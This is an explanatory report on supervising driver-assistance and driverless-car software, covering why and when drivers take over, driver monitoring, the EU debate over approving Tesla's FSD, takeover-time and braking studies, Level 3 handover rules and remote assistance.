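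Knowing the technology doesn't prevent lapses either. In 2026, Raffi Krikorian, who once led Uber's work on self-driving cars, published an account of a crash in his own Tesla while its software was driving. His crash fits the Swedish finding that people can know about a limitation and still expect the car to act. One driver's account can't show how often supervisors fail, especially since experts who supervise their cars for years without a crash seldom have a reason to write about it.

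### Why drivers step in without being asked

Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, analysed interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and an early version of FSD. They describe takeovers as the result of the driver, the software and other people monitoring one another. The driver judges whether the software can cope and considers what passengers and other road users will think. The software checks whether the driver is paying attention and may switch itself off.

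The reasons that drivers gave for taking over fall into roughly six groups.

| Reason | Examples from the interviews |
|---|---|
| Danger | The car steers towards adjacent traffic, runs a red light or seems about to fail |
| Discomfort | The steering is jerky, or a passenger feels unsafe |
| Delay | The driver is in a hurry or wants to pass a slower vehicle |
| Embarrassment | The car behaves oddly in front of other drivers or makes them angry |
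| Route | The car goes the wrong way or can't manage the driveway at the end |
| Distrust | The road is unfamiliar, or a new software version has bugs |

Interviewees mentioned unprotected left turns, creeping forward at junctions, and reckless drivers who followed too closely or swerved into the lane. A single turn can give the driver several reasons to take over, though a log would record only that the driver did so. For example, when the car keeps creeping and stopping, the driver may worry about an oncoming car, the passenger may tense up, and someone behind may honk.

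Some people took over because they enjoy driving, and others because they wanted to test a new release. Interviewees also described the software switching itself off while they were supervising it properly. Nordhoff and De Winter included a reason only if it came up at least five times, but they didn't measure how often each one occurs on the road. They recruited in Tesla forums and social media groups, and 91% of the respondents were men. These owners may be more tolerant of the software's faults than other drivers, or quicker to notice them.

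In a 2026 survey of 271 drivers in Minnesota, drivers' attitudes predicted takeovers better than the junction's design did. A survey can't show what these drivers would do with an oncoming car 60 m away. But if the finding holds on the road, two drivers in identical cars will step in at different times on the same turn, and redesigning the junction alone will not remove the difference.

### Unnecessary takeovers and missing ones

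After stepping in, a driver rarely learns whether it was necessary. If they brake before the car pulls out, nobody can be certain that it would have done so. The same is true of the overtaking attempts that the driver in Belgium stopped.

In many takeovers the car would have coped on its own, but the driver can still have been right to step in. Suppose a crash is 1,000 times as bad as braking unnecessarily. Braking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a crash is above about 0.1%, so a sensible driver will usually turn out to have braked unnecessarily. The calculation changes when stepping in is itself dangerous. Braking halfway through a left turn can leave the car across the oncoming lane, so an unnecessary takeover there is much worse than losing a few seconds.

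Drivers who often take over for other reasons can still fail to do so when it's needed. Someone who takes over every morning because the car is slow at a left turn may feel vigilant, but that practice doesn't prepare them for a fault that occurs without the car hesitating or making them uncomfortable. The Swedish drivers who never steered had spent half an hour with nothing to annoy or embarrass them.

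### When to step in at a turn, a narrow road or a cut-in

Drivers can guard against waiting too long by deciding, before each manoeuvre, what the car should do and by what point it should have started. If it hasn't started by then, they step in. No trial has shown that this is the best method, but it follows from the fact that these manoeuvres leave little time and drivers tend to keep expecting the car to act.

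| Manoeuvre | Signs of trouble | Latest useful point |
|---|---|---|
| Turn across traffic | The car is in the wrong lane, or it moves when the driver would still wait | Before its front enters the oncoming lane |
| Narrow road | It holds its speed, weaves, or slows without moving over | Before the last place to pull in |
| Cut-in | There is no slowing within a second | While normal hard braking can still match the other vehicle's speed |

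Suppose the car starts the turn from rest and accelerates at 2 m/s². If the driver begins braking 1 second later, at 6 m/s², the car travels about 1.3 m in total before it stops. If it was waiting right at the edge of the oncoming lane, it stops inside that lane. The driver therefore has to judge the gap, with a foot over the brake, while the car is still waiting.

The Swedish results suggest how much drivers' expectations affect their response time. The low-trust drivers typically steered about 1.1 seconds after the object reappeared, and the high-trust drivers after about 1.9 seconds. If a driver takes 1.9 seconds to brake at the left turn, the car travels about 4.8 m before it stops, more than the width of a normal lane. This is only an illustration, because steering and braking are different responses, but a delay of less than a second caused by misplaced confidence is enough to change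 the result.

On a narrow road, the point to watch is the last place to pull in before meeting an oncoming car. A driver who takes over after passing it may still be able to prevent a collision but will probably have to reverse. Two cars approaching each other at 30 km/h each need a combined 26 m to stop, and they close that distance in about 1.6 seconds.

For a cut-in, the driver's last chance to decide comes at:

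time left = gap ÷ closing speed − closing speed ÷ (2 × braking) − driver's delay

For the van 12 m ahead and 4 m/s slower, with braking at 6 m/s² and a delay of 1 second:

12 ÷ 4 − 4 ÷ (2 × 6) − 1 ≈ 1.7 s

A driver who gives the software 1 second to begin slowing has about 0.7 seconds to spare, and taking 1.9 seconds to respond uses up that margin. If the van brakes, there is even less time, so the driver should move a foot to the brake pedal as soon as the van starts to come across, before deciding whether to press it.

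### How the car monitors its driver

Carmakers monitor drivers who are supervising the software in two main ways. Sensors in the steering wheel detect touch or the small twisting force from a resting hand. A camera in the cabin tracks the driver's head and eyes to estimate whether the driver is looking at the road. If the driver fails a check, the car usually shows a message, then adds a sound and eventually restricts the software.

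European rules in force when Pipkorn and colleagues did their work allowed drivers to keep their hands off the wheel for 15 seconds before a visual warning and 30 seconds before an audible one. At 50 km/h, a car covers more than 200 m in 15 seconds. The Swedish experiment warned drivers sooner, with a message after 5 seconds and a sound after 10, but still found no clear benefit from the hands-on rule.

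Wheel sensors also don't measure whether the driver is watching the road. Drivers can hold the wheel while reading a phone on their lap, and some Tesla users have deliberately imitated the movements the sensor is designed to detect, as Nordhoff and De Winter note from earlier research. Cameras monitor attention more directly, by detecting closed eyes or repeated glances at a screen. In the Swedish study, such behaviour had some value as a warning, since about 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the half-hour before.

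A camera that tracks the driver's gaze can't detect what the driver expects the car to do. The drivers in Sweden were looking straight at the object in the final seconds, so the camera would have found nothing wrong. A warning that the software couldn't handle the object would probably have been more useful, but the software can only give that warning if it detects that it can't.

Monitoring can also fail at the simpler task of detecting that a driver is asleep. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a US congressman asked NHTSA in September whether Tesla's system works. The 43 cases justify the question, but they don't show how often the monitoring misses a sleeping driver, because the videos leave out drivers it woke.

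In Europe, FSD checks that the driver's eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take the wheel. According to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, the car warns an inattentive driver, who must then show that they are paying attention, and the software becomes temporarily unavailable if the driver remains inattentive.

RDW approved stricter monitoring in November 2026. *特斯拉欧洲版 FSD 再加安全限制*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists earlier warnings for inattention and a requirement to hold the wheel above 130 km/h. If the driver looks away during a manoeuvre, the system immediately records a full violation, or strike. This rule suits turns and lane changes better than a single limit on how long the driver may look away throughout the trip, because a two-second glance away is far more dangerous halfway through a left turn than on an empty straight road.

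Tesla has been moving in the other direction in the United States, where its reminders to drivers are looser, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*, which relays a report by Electrek. American drivers have been able to keep their hands off the wheel at any speed since Tesla switched to camera monitoring in 2024. Elon Musk told shareholders in November 2025 that the company would soon in effect let people text while using FSD, and later said that it depended on the traffic. Texting while driving is illegal in 49 states. Even if the software allows it, texting keeps drivers from watching the road, which is the first step in supervising the software.

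### The exemption from Regulation 171

Tesla's software doesn't fully meet UN Regulation 171, the international rule for Level 2 systems that control both steering and speed. The company therefore used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law, which lets a national authority approve new technology that conflicts with existing rules. The approval is provisional and applies only in that country until the member states vote, although other countries can choose to accept it.

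Part of the conflict comes from how the software works. The case for an exemption is that an end-to-end network can't always keep within Regulation 171's specific limits, and that the usual tests depend on engineers being able to repeat a situation and get much the same response.

In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a Brussels-based safety group, objects to hands-off driving and to manoeuvres that the system starts by itself. It says that FSD appears to go beyond even the amendments to Regulation 171 that were still to come. System-initiated manoeuvres are harder to supervise because a driver who hasn't requested a lane change, for example, doesn't know it is coming and must notice it and judge it at the same time.

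RDW approved FSD on 10 April 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports that the decision involved 18 months of testing, 1.6 million km of European road data and more than 400 requirements. The approval lets drivers take their hands off the wheel in suitable conditions.

### The arguments over the Dutch approval

Tesla's case in Europe rests on the testing, close monitoring of the driver and its own collision statistics. RDW supports much of this case, saying that correct use of the system makes roads safer and that strict monitoring makes the system safer than other driver assistance. RDW says in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it carried out an extensive independent investigation and didn't rely only on information from the manufacturer. In June, RDW rejected critics' claim that Tesla had given regulators misleading safety data, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator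 rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026).

ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* says supporters should provide evidence that the system is safer than a car with only the crash-avoidance technology that EU law already requires, such as automatic braking, and that it doesn't introduce new risks. ETSC says no public evidence settles either point. Popa reports that Tesla asked to keep its safety file sealed, so outside researchers can't check whether the unpublished evidence settles them.

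This objection is hard to answer with RDW's assurances alone, because a regulator can test a system carefully and still be unable to show that ordinary owners will supervise it well a year later. The available figures from Dutch roads don't settle it either. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* quotes the Dutch as saying in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered about 24 million km with the software "without any relevant incidents". That is only about 600 km per car, too little for many owners to have grown complacent. At five deaths per billion kilometres, a plausible rate for western European roads, 24 million km would produce about 0.12 deaths on average, so no fatal crash would be expected even if the system were somewhat worse than an ordinary driver. Less serious crashes would be more informative, but it isn't clear which incidents counted as relevant.

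ETSC also points to the American investigations of FSD. RDW replies that the European and American versions differ and aren't directly comparable. That equally weakens arguments against the European approval based on American crashes and arguments for it based on American safety figures.

Sweden's Transport Administration said in a letter obtained by Reuters and described by TechCentral.ie that the EU shouldn't approve FSD unless Tesla removed the software's ability to exceed speed limits. FSD had let drivers set a margin of up to 50% above the limit. On 3 November, RDW approved a 10% cap, which Germany had negotiated with Tesla. According to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026), the margin resets to zero each time the car starts.

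On a French motorway with a limit of 130 km/h, the highest setting falls from 195 to 143 km/h, a large reduction but not the removal that Sweden asked for. The new cap also doesn't correct wrong limits on the screen. If the software applies the cap to the limit it displays, it could still drive at 55 km/h in the Belgian 30 km/h streets that it showed as 50. The November update also changes the driving model, which may improve how the software reads limits, but the Belgian test took place before those changes.

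### The EU vote

The vote on Tesla's system could change what every carmaker may sell. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* explains that once the EU authorises an exemption under Article 39, Article 40 requires the Commission to start adapting the rules concerned, in this case by proposing amendments to Regulation 171. The committee meets behind closed doors, and ETSC complains that outside groups have no formal opportunity to question the evidence.

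Meetings in June and October passed without a vote. The EU postponed the next one to 15 December 2026, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026), and the meeting's draft agenda lists the request "with possible vote". Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

Germany has said it will vote in favour. France had refused to authorise the system as it stood and raised concerns about speeding and driver attention, but on 4 December Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reported that France would vote for approval. If all 12 countries that already allow the software also vote in favour, Tesla would have the support of 14 countries with about 62% of the population. It would still need at least one more,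 and adding a small country would meet the 15-country threshold but not the 65% population threshold.

A rejection would also affect the system's current users. According to the Danish road authority, cited by TechCentral.ie, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months, and the countries that based their own approvals on it would have to withdraw them.

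## Taking over: time, braking and steering

A driver who decides to step in, or who gets a signal to do so, still has to bring the car under control. At 50 km/h, the car covers 14 m for every second this takes.

Takeovers on request and driver-initiated takeovers pass through the same stages, but a supervising driver has a head start.

| Stage | Takeover on request | Driver-initiated takeover |
|---|---|---|
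| Looking up | The driver leaves a film or a message and finds the road | The driver should already be watching |
| Understanding | The driver works out where the other vehicles are and what the problem is | The driver realizes that the software won't deal with the problem |
| Hands and feet | The driver puts down whatever they are holding and reaches for the wheel and pedals | A foot may already be over the brake |
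| First input | Often a button or a grip on the wheel, before any avoiding action | Braking or steering, which often switches the software off as well |
| Stable control | The car holds a steady line at a safe distance | The same |

When the car asks the driver to take over, much of the delay can come from putting down a phone or a cup of coffee. Drivers who must take over without a request are more often delayed by the time it takes to realize they need to. Most of the Swedish drivers who hit the object on the test track were looking at the road, but they expected the car to act.

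A takeover request also gives researchers a clear moment to start timing the driver's response. When a driver brakes without a request, logs don't record when the driver first noticed the danger, so researchers usually measure from the disengagement.

### How long drivers take after a request

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long drivers take to resume control when nothing is urgent. They tested 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h), sometimes with a distracting task. Requests to take over came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds in normal motorway traffic, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to respond, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). With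 a distracting task, they were slower on average and their times varied more.

A driver with no reason to hurry can finish reading a paragraph before taking over, so the 25.7 seconds doesn't show how long anyone needs in an emergency. But a car that hands over control after a fixed delay based on the average driver will do so before many drivers are ready. Stanton told The Engineer that designers have to accommodate the full range of response times, not just the mean or median.

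Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* to find out what changes the average. Drivers took over sooner when:

- the situation was more urgent
- they weren't holding a device or doing a task that kept their eyes off the road
- the request used sound or vibration, compared with a purely visual request or none
- they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment.

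Age had no consistent effect. The finding on previous takeovers suggests that experiments with repeated requests overstate how quickly drivers take over in daily use. An owner who gets a takeover request once a month is more like a participant on their first attempt than on their fifth.

Zhang and colleagues also found that takeover times varied more when the average was longer. Suppose the average rises from 3 to 5 seconds and the standard deviation from 1 to 2 seconds. A design that allows for the average plus two standard deviations must then allow 9 seconds instead of 5, an increase of 4 seconds, even though the average driver needs only 2 seconds more.

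### More warning, and what drivers do with it

The time budget is the time from the takeover request until the car reaches the hazard. Most early studies gave drivers about 7 seconds and sounded the request just as the hazard appeared. In one review of such studies, drivers took only about 0.27 seconds longer to take over for each extra second of budget. If that holds for longer budgets, which is uncertain, 10 more seconds of warning would give drivers about 7.3 more seconds between taking control and reaching the hazard.

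Most of the research in a 2020 review by Weaver and DeLucia shows that drivers with less time to take over respond sooner but control the car less well. In a 2013 simulator experiment, drivers who had 5 or 7 seconds to take over left their lane, steered late, or accelerated and braked two to three times as strongly as people who had been driving by hand.

*It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) tested longer warnings on a real track, using the same inflatable-car scene as the study of 76 supervising drivers. This time, 33 participants could read or use a phone while a hidden driver imitated a Level 3 system. Of these, 17 received the take-over request 9 seconds before reaching the object, and the other 16 received it 18 seconds before. They had 6 seconds to switch the automation off by holding down two buttons.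 A comparison group of 15 drove with adaptive cruise control and did their own steering.

Nobody hit the object. Drivers in both request groups took about the same time to look up, end their task, grip the wheel and switch the automation off. But those with 18 seconds braked earlier, some before the object came into view. Those with 9 seconds responded slightly later than the cruise-control group.

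In the earlier study, 21 of 76 supervising drivers crashed, even though they had far less to do before they could respond. The request probably explains the difference, because it told drivers that they now had to drive. With 33 drivers, the true crash rate among drivers who received a request could still be as high as about 9%, well below the supervisors' 28%. The participants all worked for Volvo and knew that a request could come at any time, so ordinary owners might do worse.

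### What a Level 3 car does while it waits

Under UN Regulation 157, the car can't hand over control and let go. It has to keep driving throughout a transition period, which starts with the request. The version that the United Nations put into force in January 2023 sets out the steps:

1. The car shows a visual signal and adds a sound or vibration. Any film or game on its own screens stops.
2. After 4 seconds at the latest, the warning becomes stronger and must include something the driver can feel, such as a vibration.
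3. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car may begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, which means bringing itself to a stop. It may not start this until 10 seconds after the request, except after a severe failure, when it can start at once.
4. The car puts on its hazard lights and slows, normally at no more than 4 m/s². It stops in its lane or, if it can change lanes safely, in a better place such as the hard shoulder.
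5. It then switches the system off. The driver can't use it again until after restarting the car.

The driver can end the handover by taking hold of the wheel, but the car must also confirm that they are attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road. This guards against a driver grabbing the wheel while still reading. The car must also ask the driver to take over if they unfasten the seat belt or leave the seat for more than a second.

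At 50 km/h, a car that waits the full 10 seconds for the driver and then brakes at 4 m/s² travels about 163 m and stops after 13.5 seconds. The slowest driver in the Southampton simulator took longer than that to take over, so the car would already have stopped. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 524 m. The regulation requires it to be able to stop before any planned event that ends the system's operation, such as a motorway exit, even if nobody responds, so it must make the request at least that far ahead.

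Drivers can't count on having 10 seconds before an unexpected hazard. A system approved for 130 km/h must detect objects at least 150 m ahead, a distance the car covers in 4.2 seconds at that speed. If the system first detects a fallen load at 150 m and alerts the driver, it must also brake while the driver is still putting down the phone, because the car needs 130 m to stop at 5 m/s².

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulations set common safety requirements and a shared method for checking that vehicles meet them.

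### Why a request can't rescue a turn

The times in these studies and rules are long compared with a junction.

| Time | What it represents | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 s | Fastest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment | 26 m |
| 4 s | Latest point for the stronger warning under Regulation 157 | 56 m |
| 7 s | Usual time budget in early studies | 97 m |
| 10 s | Earliest start of the stop under Regulation 157 | 139 m |
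| 18 s | Early request on the Swedish track | 250 m |
| 25.7 s | Slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment | 357 m |

In the left turn described earlier, the car needed 3.5 seconds to travel the 12 m required to clear the oncoming lane. Suppose the software detects after 1 second that the gap is too short and asks the driver to take over. A driver who matches the quickest response in the simulator has control 1.9 seconds later. By then the car has moved 8.4 m and is travelling at 21 km/h. If the driver brakes at 6 m/s², the car stops after another 2.8 m, with its tail still 0.8 m inside the oncoming lane. If the driver accelerates instead, the car clears the lane only slightly sooner than it would have anyway. A driver who takes 3 seconds to respond gets control half a second after the turn has ended.

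A request to take over would have to come before the turn to be useful. At 50 km/h, a car ten seconds from the junction is 139 m away, too far to predict which gaps the oncoming traffic will leave. It can hand the whole turn to the driver at that distance, but it can't single out the turns it would get wrong. On city streets, the driver therefore has to catch these errors without a request.

### 16,446 takeovers on ordinary roads

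The ADAS-TO study, described in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), collected 16,446 clips of takeovers by 364 supervising drivers in 99 car models, mostly in North America. Each clip covers 10 seconds before and 10 seconds after the disengagement, and includes video of the road and a record of the pedals, steering and vehicle ahead. Some drivers used openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software, to control the car. In about two-thirds of the clips, the car's factory system drove and the openpilot equipment only recorded.

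The main analysis leaves out turns and lane changes. It also leaves out stops for red lights and stop signs, because drivers often take over there for reasons unrelated to danger. The remaining 6,206 takeovers happened while the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. The results therefore don't cover the left turn, and they apply to the van that cuts in only once it is in the lane ahead.

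In 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the software disengaged. The median lead was 0.08 seconds, or about 1 m of travel at 50 km/h. The software often switches off because the driver presses the brake, so the order partly reflects how each car is built and is weak evidence of how early the driver noticed the danger.

The gap to the vehicle ahead often became more dangerous after the driver took over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at disengagement. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (TTC) fell lower in the next 5 seconds than it had in the previous 5. In takeovers with braking, the average TTC was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. This figure is the low point of an average curve, so it doesn't measure any one driver's reaction time.

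These figures don't show that taking over made things worse. If both vehicles hold their speed, time to collision falls by a second every second, so it will be lower just after the disengagement unless the driver's braking takes effect almost immediately. Drivers also tend to take over when a situation is already getting worse. The recordings can't show what the software would have done if it had stayed on.

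In Wang and Zhou's data, the danger often outlasted the disengagement. They counted a conflict as resolved once time to collision (TTC) had returned to its earlier level, or the car had stopped closing in on the vehicle ahead, for at least a second. In the 2,031 cases, this took a median of about 2.1 seconds, and around a quarter of the conflicts were still unresolved after 5 seconds. The estimate is less certain where the equipment lost track of the vehicle ahead.

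The researchers also reviewed 749 safety-critical cases, chosen for signs such as a very low time to collision (TTC), hard braking or a large swing in the lane. In 43.1% of these cases, the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead. A sudden cut-in was involved in 10.9%, and oncoming traffic in another 3.9%. In the rapid-closing cases, the lowest TTC after the takeover had a median of 2.5 seconds and was below 2 seconds in 40%.

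In about 30% of the rapid-closing cases, the vehicle ahead was clearly visible in the video but missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded data. The recordings don't show which vehicle the factory system had selected to follow, so the software may have failed to detect the vehicle ahead, or the recording equipment may be at fault.

The study is much larger than the track experiments, but its drivers aren't a random sample. Many are volunteers who had fitted openpilot equipment to their own cars, and some contributed far more clips than others. Sorting the clips also required some judgment. When the team relabelled 325 of them without seeing the original labels, 79.4% of the new labels matched the originals.

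### When the time to collision starts to rise

A driver can brake correctly and still see the TTC fall for a moment. Wang and Zhou give its rate of change as:

change in TTC per second = −1 + s × b ÷ c²

Here s is the gap, c is the closing speed and b is the relative braking, meaning how much harder the car is braking than the vehicle ahead. The −1 means that TTC falls by one second every second when there is no relative braking. TTC starts to rise once the relative braking exceeds c² ÷ s.

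At a 15 m gap closing at 5 m/s, TTC is 3 seconds, and it rises only once relative braking exceeds:

5² ÷ 15 ≈ 1.67 m/s²

If the vehicle ahead is braking at 3 m/s², the driver must brake at more than 4.67 m/s² for the time to collision (TTC) to rise. If the driver brakes 1 m/s² harder than the vehicle ahead, TTC falls by 0.4 seconds per second. If the driver brakes 4 m/s² harder, TTC rises by 1.4 seconds per second, although the gap keeps shrinking until the speeds match.

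To avoid touching the vehicle ahead, the driver needs only half as much relative braking, c² ÷ 2s, which is 0.83 m/s² in this example. A driver who brakes steadily at 1.25 m/s² more than the vehicle ahead will see the TTC dip slightly and then recover, and will end up 5 m behind it. Some drivers in ADAS-TO whose TTC was falling may therefore have been braking hard enough.

Delay raises both figures quickly, as the same example shows if nobody brakes at first:

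| Delay before braking | Gap left | TTC | Relative braking above which TTC rises | Least relative braking that avoids contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 15 m | 3 s | 1.7 m/s² | 0.8 m/s² |
| 1 s | 10 m | 2 s | 2.5 m/s² | 1.3 m/s² |
| 1.9 s | 5.5 m | 1.1 s | 4.5 m/s² | 2.3 m/s² |

Most drivers braked harder than the least they needed. Wang and Zhou fitted a formula to 822 takeovers in which the driver went on following the same vehicle:

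braking = 3.21 × v^0.74 × s^−0.22 × looming

Here v is the car's speed in m/s, and looming is the closing speed divided by the gap, which measures how fast the vehicle ahead seems to grow in the driver's view. The whole response lags by about a third of a second. At a given speed and gap, doubling the looming doubles the braking. For the van 12 m ahead and 4 m/s slower, looming is 0.33 per second, and at 50 km/h the formula gives about 4.3 m/s². The car needs only 0.7 m/s² to avoid touching the van, so the typical driver brakes firmly at first and eases off as the speeds even out.

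Drivers were more likely to take over if, in the seconds before, the software had let the car close in on another vehicle faster than the same formula predicts for a human driver. But adding this difference to a statistical model that already included speed and distance barely improved its predictions of who would take over, so drivers may simply have been responding to a vehicle that was getting close.

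### Steering after a takeover

Drivers in the ADAS-TO recordings braked briefly around the disengagement but kept correcting the steering for several seconds. Braking too hard for a moment mainly affects the driver behind, while turning the wheel too far can put the car in the next lane.

How far to turn the wheel depends on speed. For gentle steering, the sideways acceleration is roughly:

a = v² × δ ÷ (n × L)

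- δ is the angle of the steering wheel, in radians.
- n is the steering ratio, the number of degrees the steering wheel turns for each degree at the front wheels.
- L is the distance between the front and rear axles.

In a car with a steering ratio of 15 and 2.9 m between the axles, turning the steering wheel by 15 degrees moves the car sideways by about 15 cm in the first second at 25 km/h, and by about 58 cm, almost four times as far, at 50 km/h. A driver who last steered in a slow queue may therefore turn the wheel too far when taking over at 50 km/h, and one who takes over after the car has slowed may turn it too little.

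Russell, Harbott and colleagues (2016) tested this kind of mismatch at Stanford University, in *Motor learning affects car-to-driver handover in automated vehicles*. People drove a short test-track course with a lane change until they knew it, and then the car drove itself. Before the drivers took back control, the researchers altered the steering ratio, so the same hand movement turned the wheels by a different amount. The drivers knew about the change, but their steering still took time to settle. They weren't distracted and had no hazard to avoid, so inattention can't explain the result. A sudden change of steering ratio is artificial, though, and may be harder to get used to than an ordinary change of speed.

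The way the software releases the steering can also cause errors. On a bend, the steering motor holds the steering wheel at an angle. If it releases the wheel before the driver has a firm grip, the front wheels tend to straighten and the car runs wide. On a bend with a radius of 150 m at 50 km/h, a car that goes straight on is about 16 cm off its path after half a second and 64 cm after a full second. If the driver is pushing against the motor to avoid something when it releases, the wheel can turn farther than the driver intended because the motor no longer resists the push.

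Later simulator work also suggests that steering is the harder way to take over. Karimi, Barbin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles*, had 30 drivers take over at 110 km/h with 5 seconds' warning. Each run allowed only one way to regain control, either the pedals, a button or steering. The last run ended in an emergency, with two crashed cars in the road just around a bend. Pedal takeovers were generally the fastest and safest, especially in the emergency. The button led to the shortest times to collision, and steering produced the strongest accelerations at merges and exits.

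Only about 10 people used each method in the emergency, so the ranking is tentative. But it fits earlier experiments in which drivers who chose to steer reacted more slowly than those who braked, and mental distraction worsened steering more than braking. Braking first has a drawback, however. In another experiment that Karimi and colleagues cite, drivers who took over by braking then needed longer to change lanes and turned the wheel farther. On the small bridge in Queensland, where the car drifted towards oncoming traffic, slowing down would have helped, but the driver had to steer as well.

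### Designing the transfer

A car that knows in advance where its software will struggle can warn the driver early, with a sound or vibration. Before a difficult city junction, for example, it could tell the driver to make the turn. At 50 km/h, a car travels 250 m in the 18 seconds that worked well on the Swedish track. In a town, that distance may include two other junctions, so the warning would also have to specify which junction it refers to. Early warning can't help with most cut-ins, because the other vehicle is still in its own lane a second or two before the driver has to brake.

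For cut-ins, the car can support the driver's braking instead. Suppose the software is braking at 3 m/s² when the driver touches the pedal lightly. If the touch switches the software off and produces only 1 m/s², the car brakes less because the driver stepped in. In the example with a 15 m gap, the TTC, which had been rising, then starts to fall. Regulation 157 prevents this in Level 3 cars by letting the driver's pedal override the system only if it brakes harder than the system does. It also requires automatic emergency braking to stay on after the system has switched off.

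Some cars also have dynamic brake support, which adds to the driver's braking when it isn't enough to avoid a crash. Wang and Zhou suggest that developers examine the need for this support throughout the seconds after a disengagement. They warn against using their figure of 1.2 seconds as a trigger. A falling time to collision would also be a poor trigger by itself, because it can fall briefly even when the driver is braking hard enough. A car that added full braking each time it fell would risk being hit from behind.

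The car should hand over the steering gradually, in a way that suits the reason for the takeover. Regulation 157 allows it to reduce its steering support step by step after the system switches off, while the driver gets used to the wheel. On a steady bend, a second or two of diminishing support gives the driver time to find the right steering angle. If the software was steering towards the oncoming lane, the same support would hold the car on the wrong path, so the steering motor should stop resisting as soon as the driver pulls firmly the other way.

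## Helping a driverless car from a distance

When the software in a driverless (Level 4) car can't determine how to proceed, the car slows or stops and requests help from a person elsewhere, sometimes in another country. This remote assistance replaces the takeover, but a remote helper usually joins only after the software has registered uncertainty, whereas a supervising driver can also correct errors the software hasn't detected. Remote assistance can therefore get an overcautious car moving again, but it does little when brittle software makes a mistake without registering uncertainty.

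### One request, step by step

Seven companies described their systems to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, lets its helpers give only information and advice. If no helper answers, the truck has to make itself safe, for example by pulling off the motorway. Motional's letter describes a typical request from a taxi that meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up area:

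1. The software recognizes that the situation is unusual, and the car comes to a safe stop.
2. The car sends the helper information about the scene and a plan for getting through it.
3. The helper approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around the blockage.
4. The software checks the suggestion against what the sensors detect at that moment. If something is in the way, the car stays put.

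Waymo's cars can also request help while they are still driving, even when the software could proceed without it. The company told Markey that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before a helper answers. When a helper does answer, the exchange takes seconds on average. In one recorded case, a helper suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to ride into the path. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, and the helper proposed a way back into traffic. The same method could free a taxi stuck behind a lorry on a narrow street, if there is room behind the taxi.

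### Advice, remote driving and staff on the spot

Remote assistance is one of three ways to get a stuck car moving.

| Method | Who steers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | The software | The advice may be late or wrong |
| Remote driving | A person elsewhere | The driver sees the road late and through cameras |
| Field recovery | A person who travels to the car | The car blocks the road until they arrive |

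Waymo says it has never used remote driving. A helper can use a tool to prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 mph (3 km/h), but as of February 2026 Waymo had used the tool only in training.

Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter, a helper can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla argues that this lets it move a badly placed car out of the way without waiting for field staff or the emergency services.

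When Tesla's taxi service opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, its cars also carried safety monitors in the front passenger seat. Electrek described the arrangement as basically the public version of FSD with the supervising driver moved to the passenger seat. Elon Musk repeatedly promised to remove the monitors by the end of 2025, but at first Tesla removed them only for employees' rides.

Having a monitor on board didn't remove the need for remote help. In July 2025, a monitor in a Tesla robotaxi asked for help because the car wouldn't move forward. The remote operator accelerated, turned left and drove over the kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another operator took over after a request for help with navigation and hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Neither car had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*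 (2026). In July 2026, Electrek reported a third crash under remote driving, in Houston.

Three Tesla crashes show that a person who takes over from a distance can make things worse, even at a jogging pace. The crash rate is unknown because Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators take control. Cars that need remote driving are also likely to be in awkward places already.

### What a distant helper can miss

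Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way network delay of about 150 milliseconds for the company's US centres and 250 milliseconds for its centres abroad. At 50 km/h, a car covers 2.1 m and 3.5 m in those times. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

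When a stopped car is waiting for advice, the helper's response time matters more than network delay. A cyclist riding at 15 km/h moves about 1 m during a 250-millisecond delay, but about 42 m while a helper studies the scene for 10 seconds. So the car has to check the advice against the current scene even if the connection is perfect.

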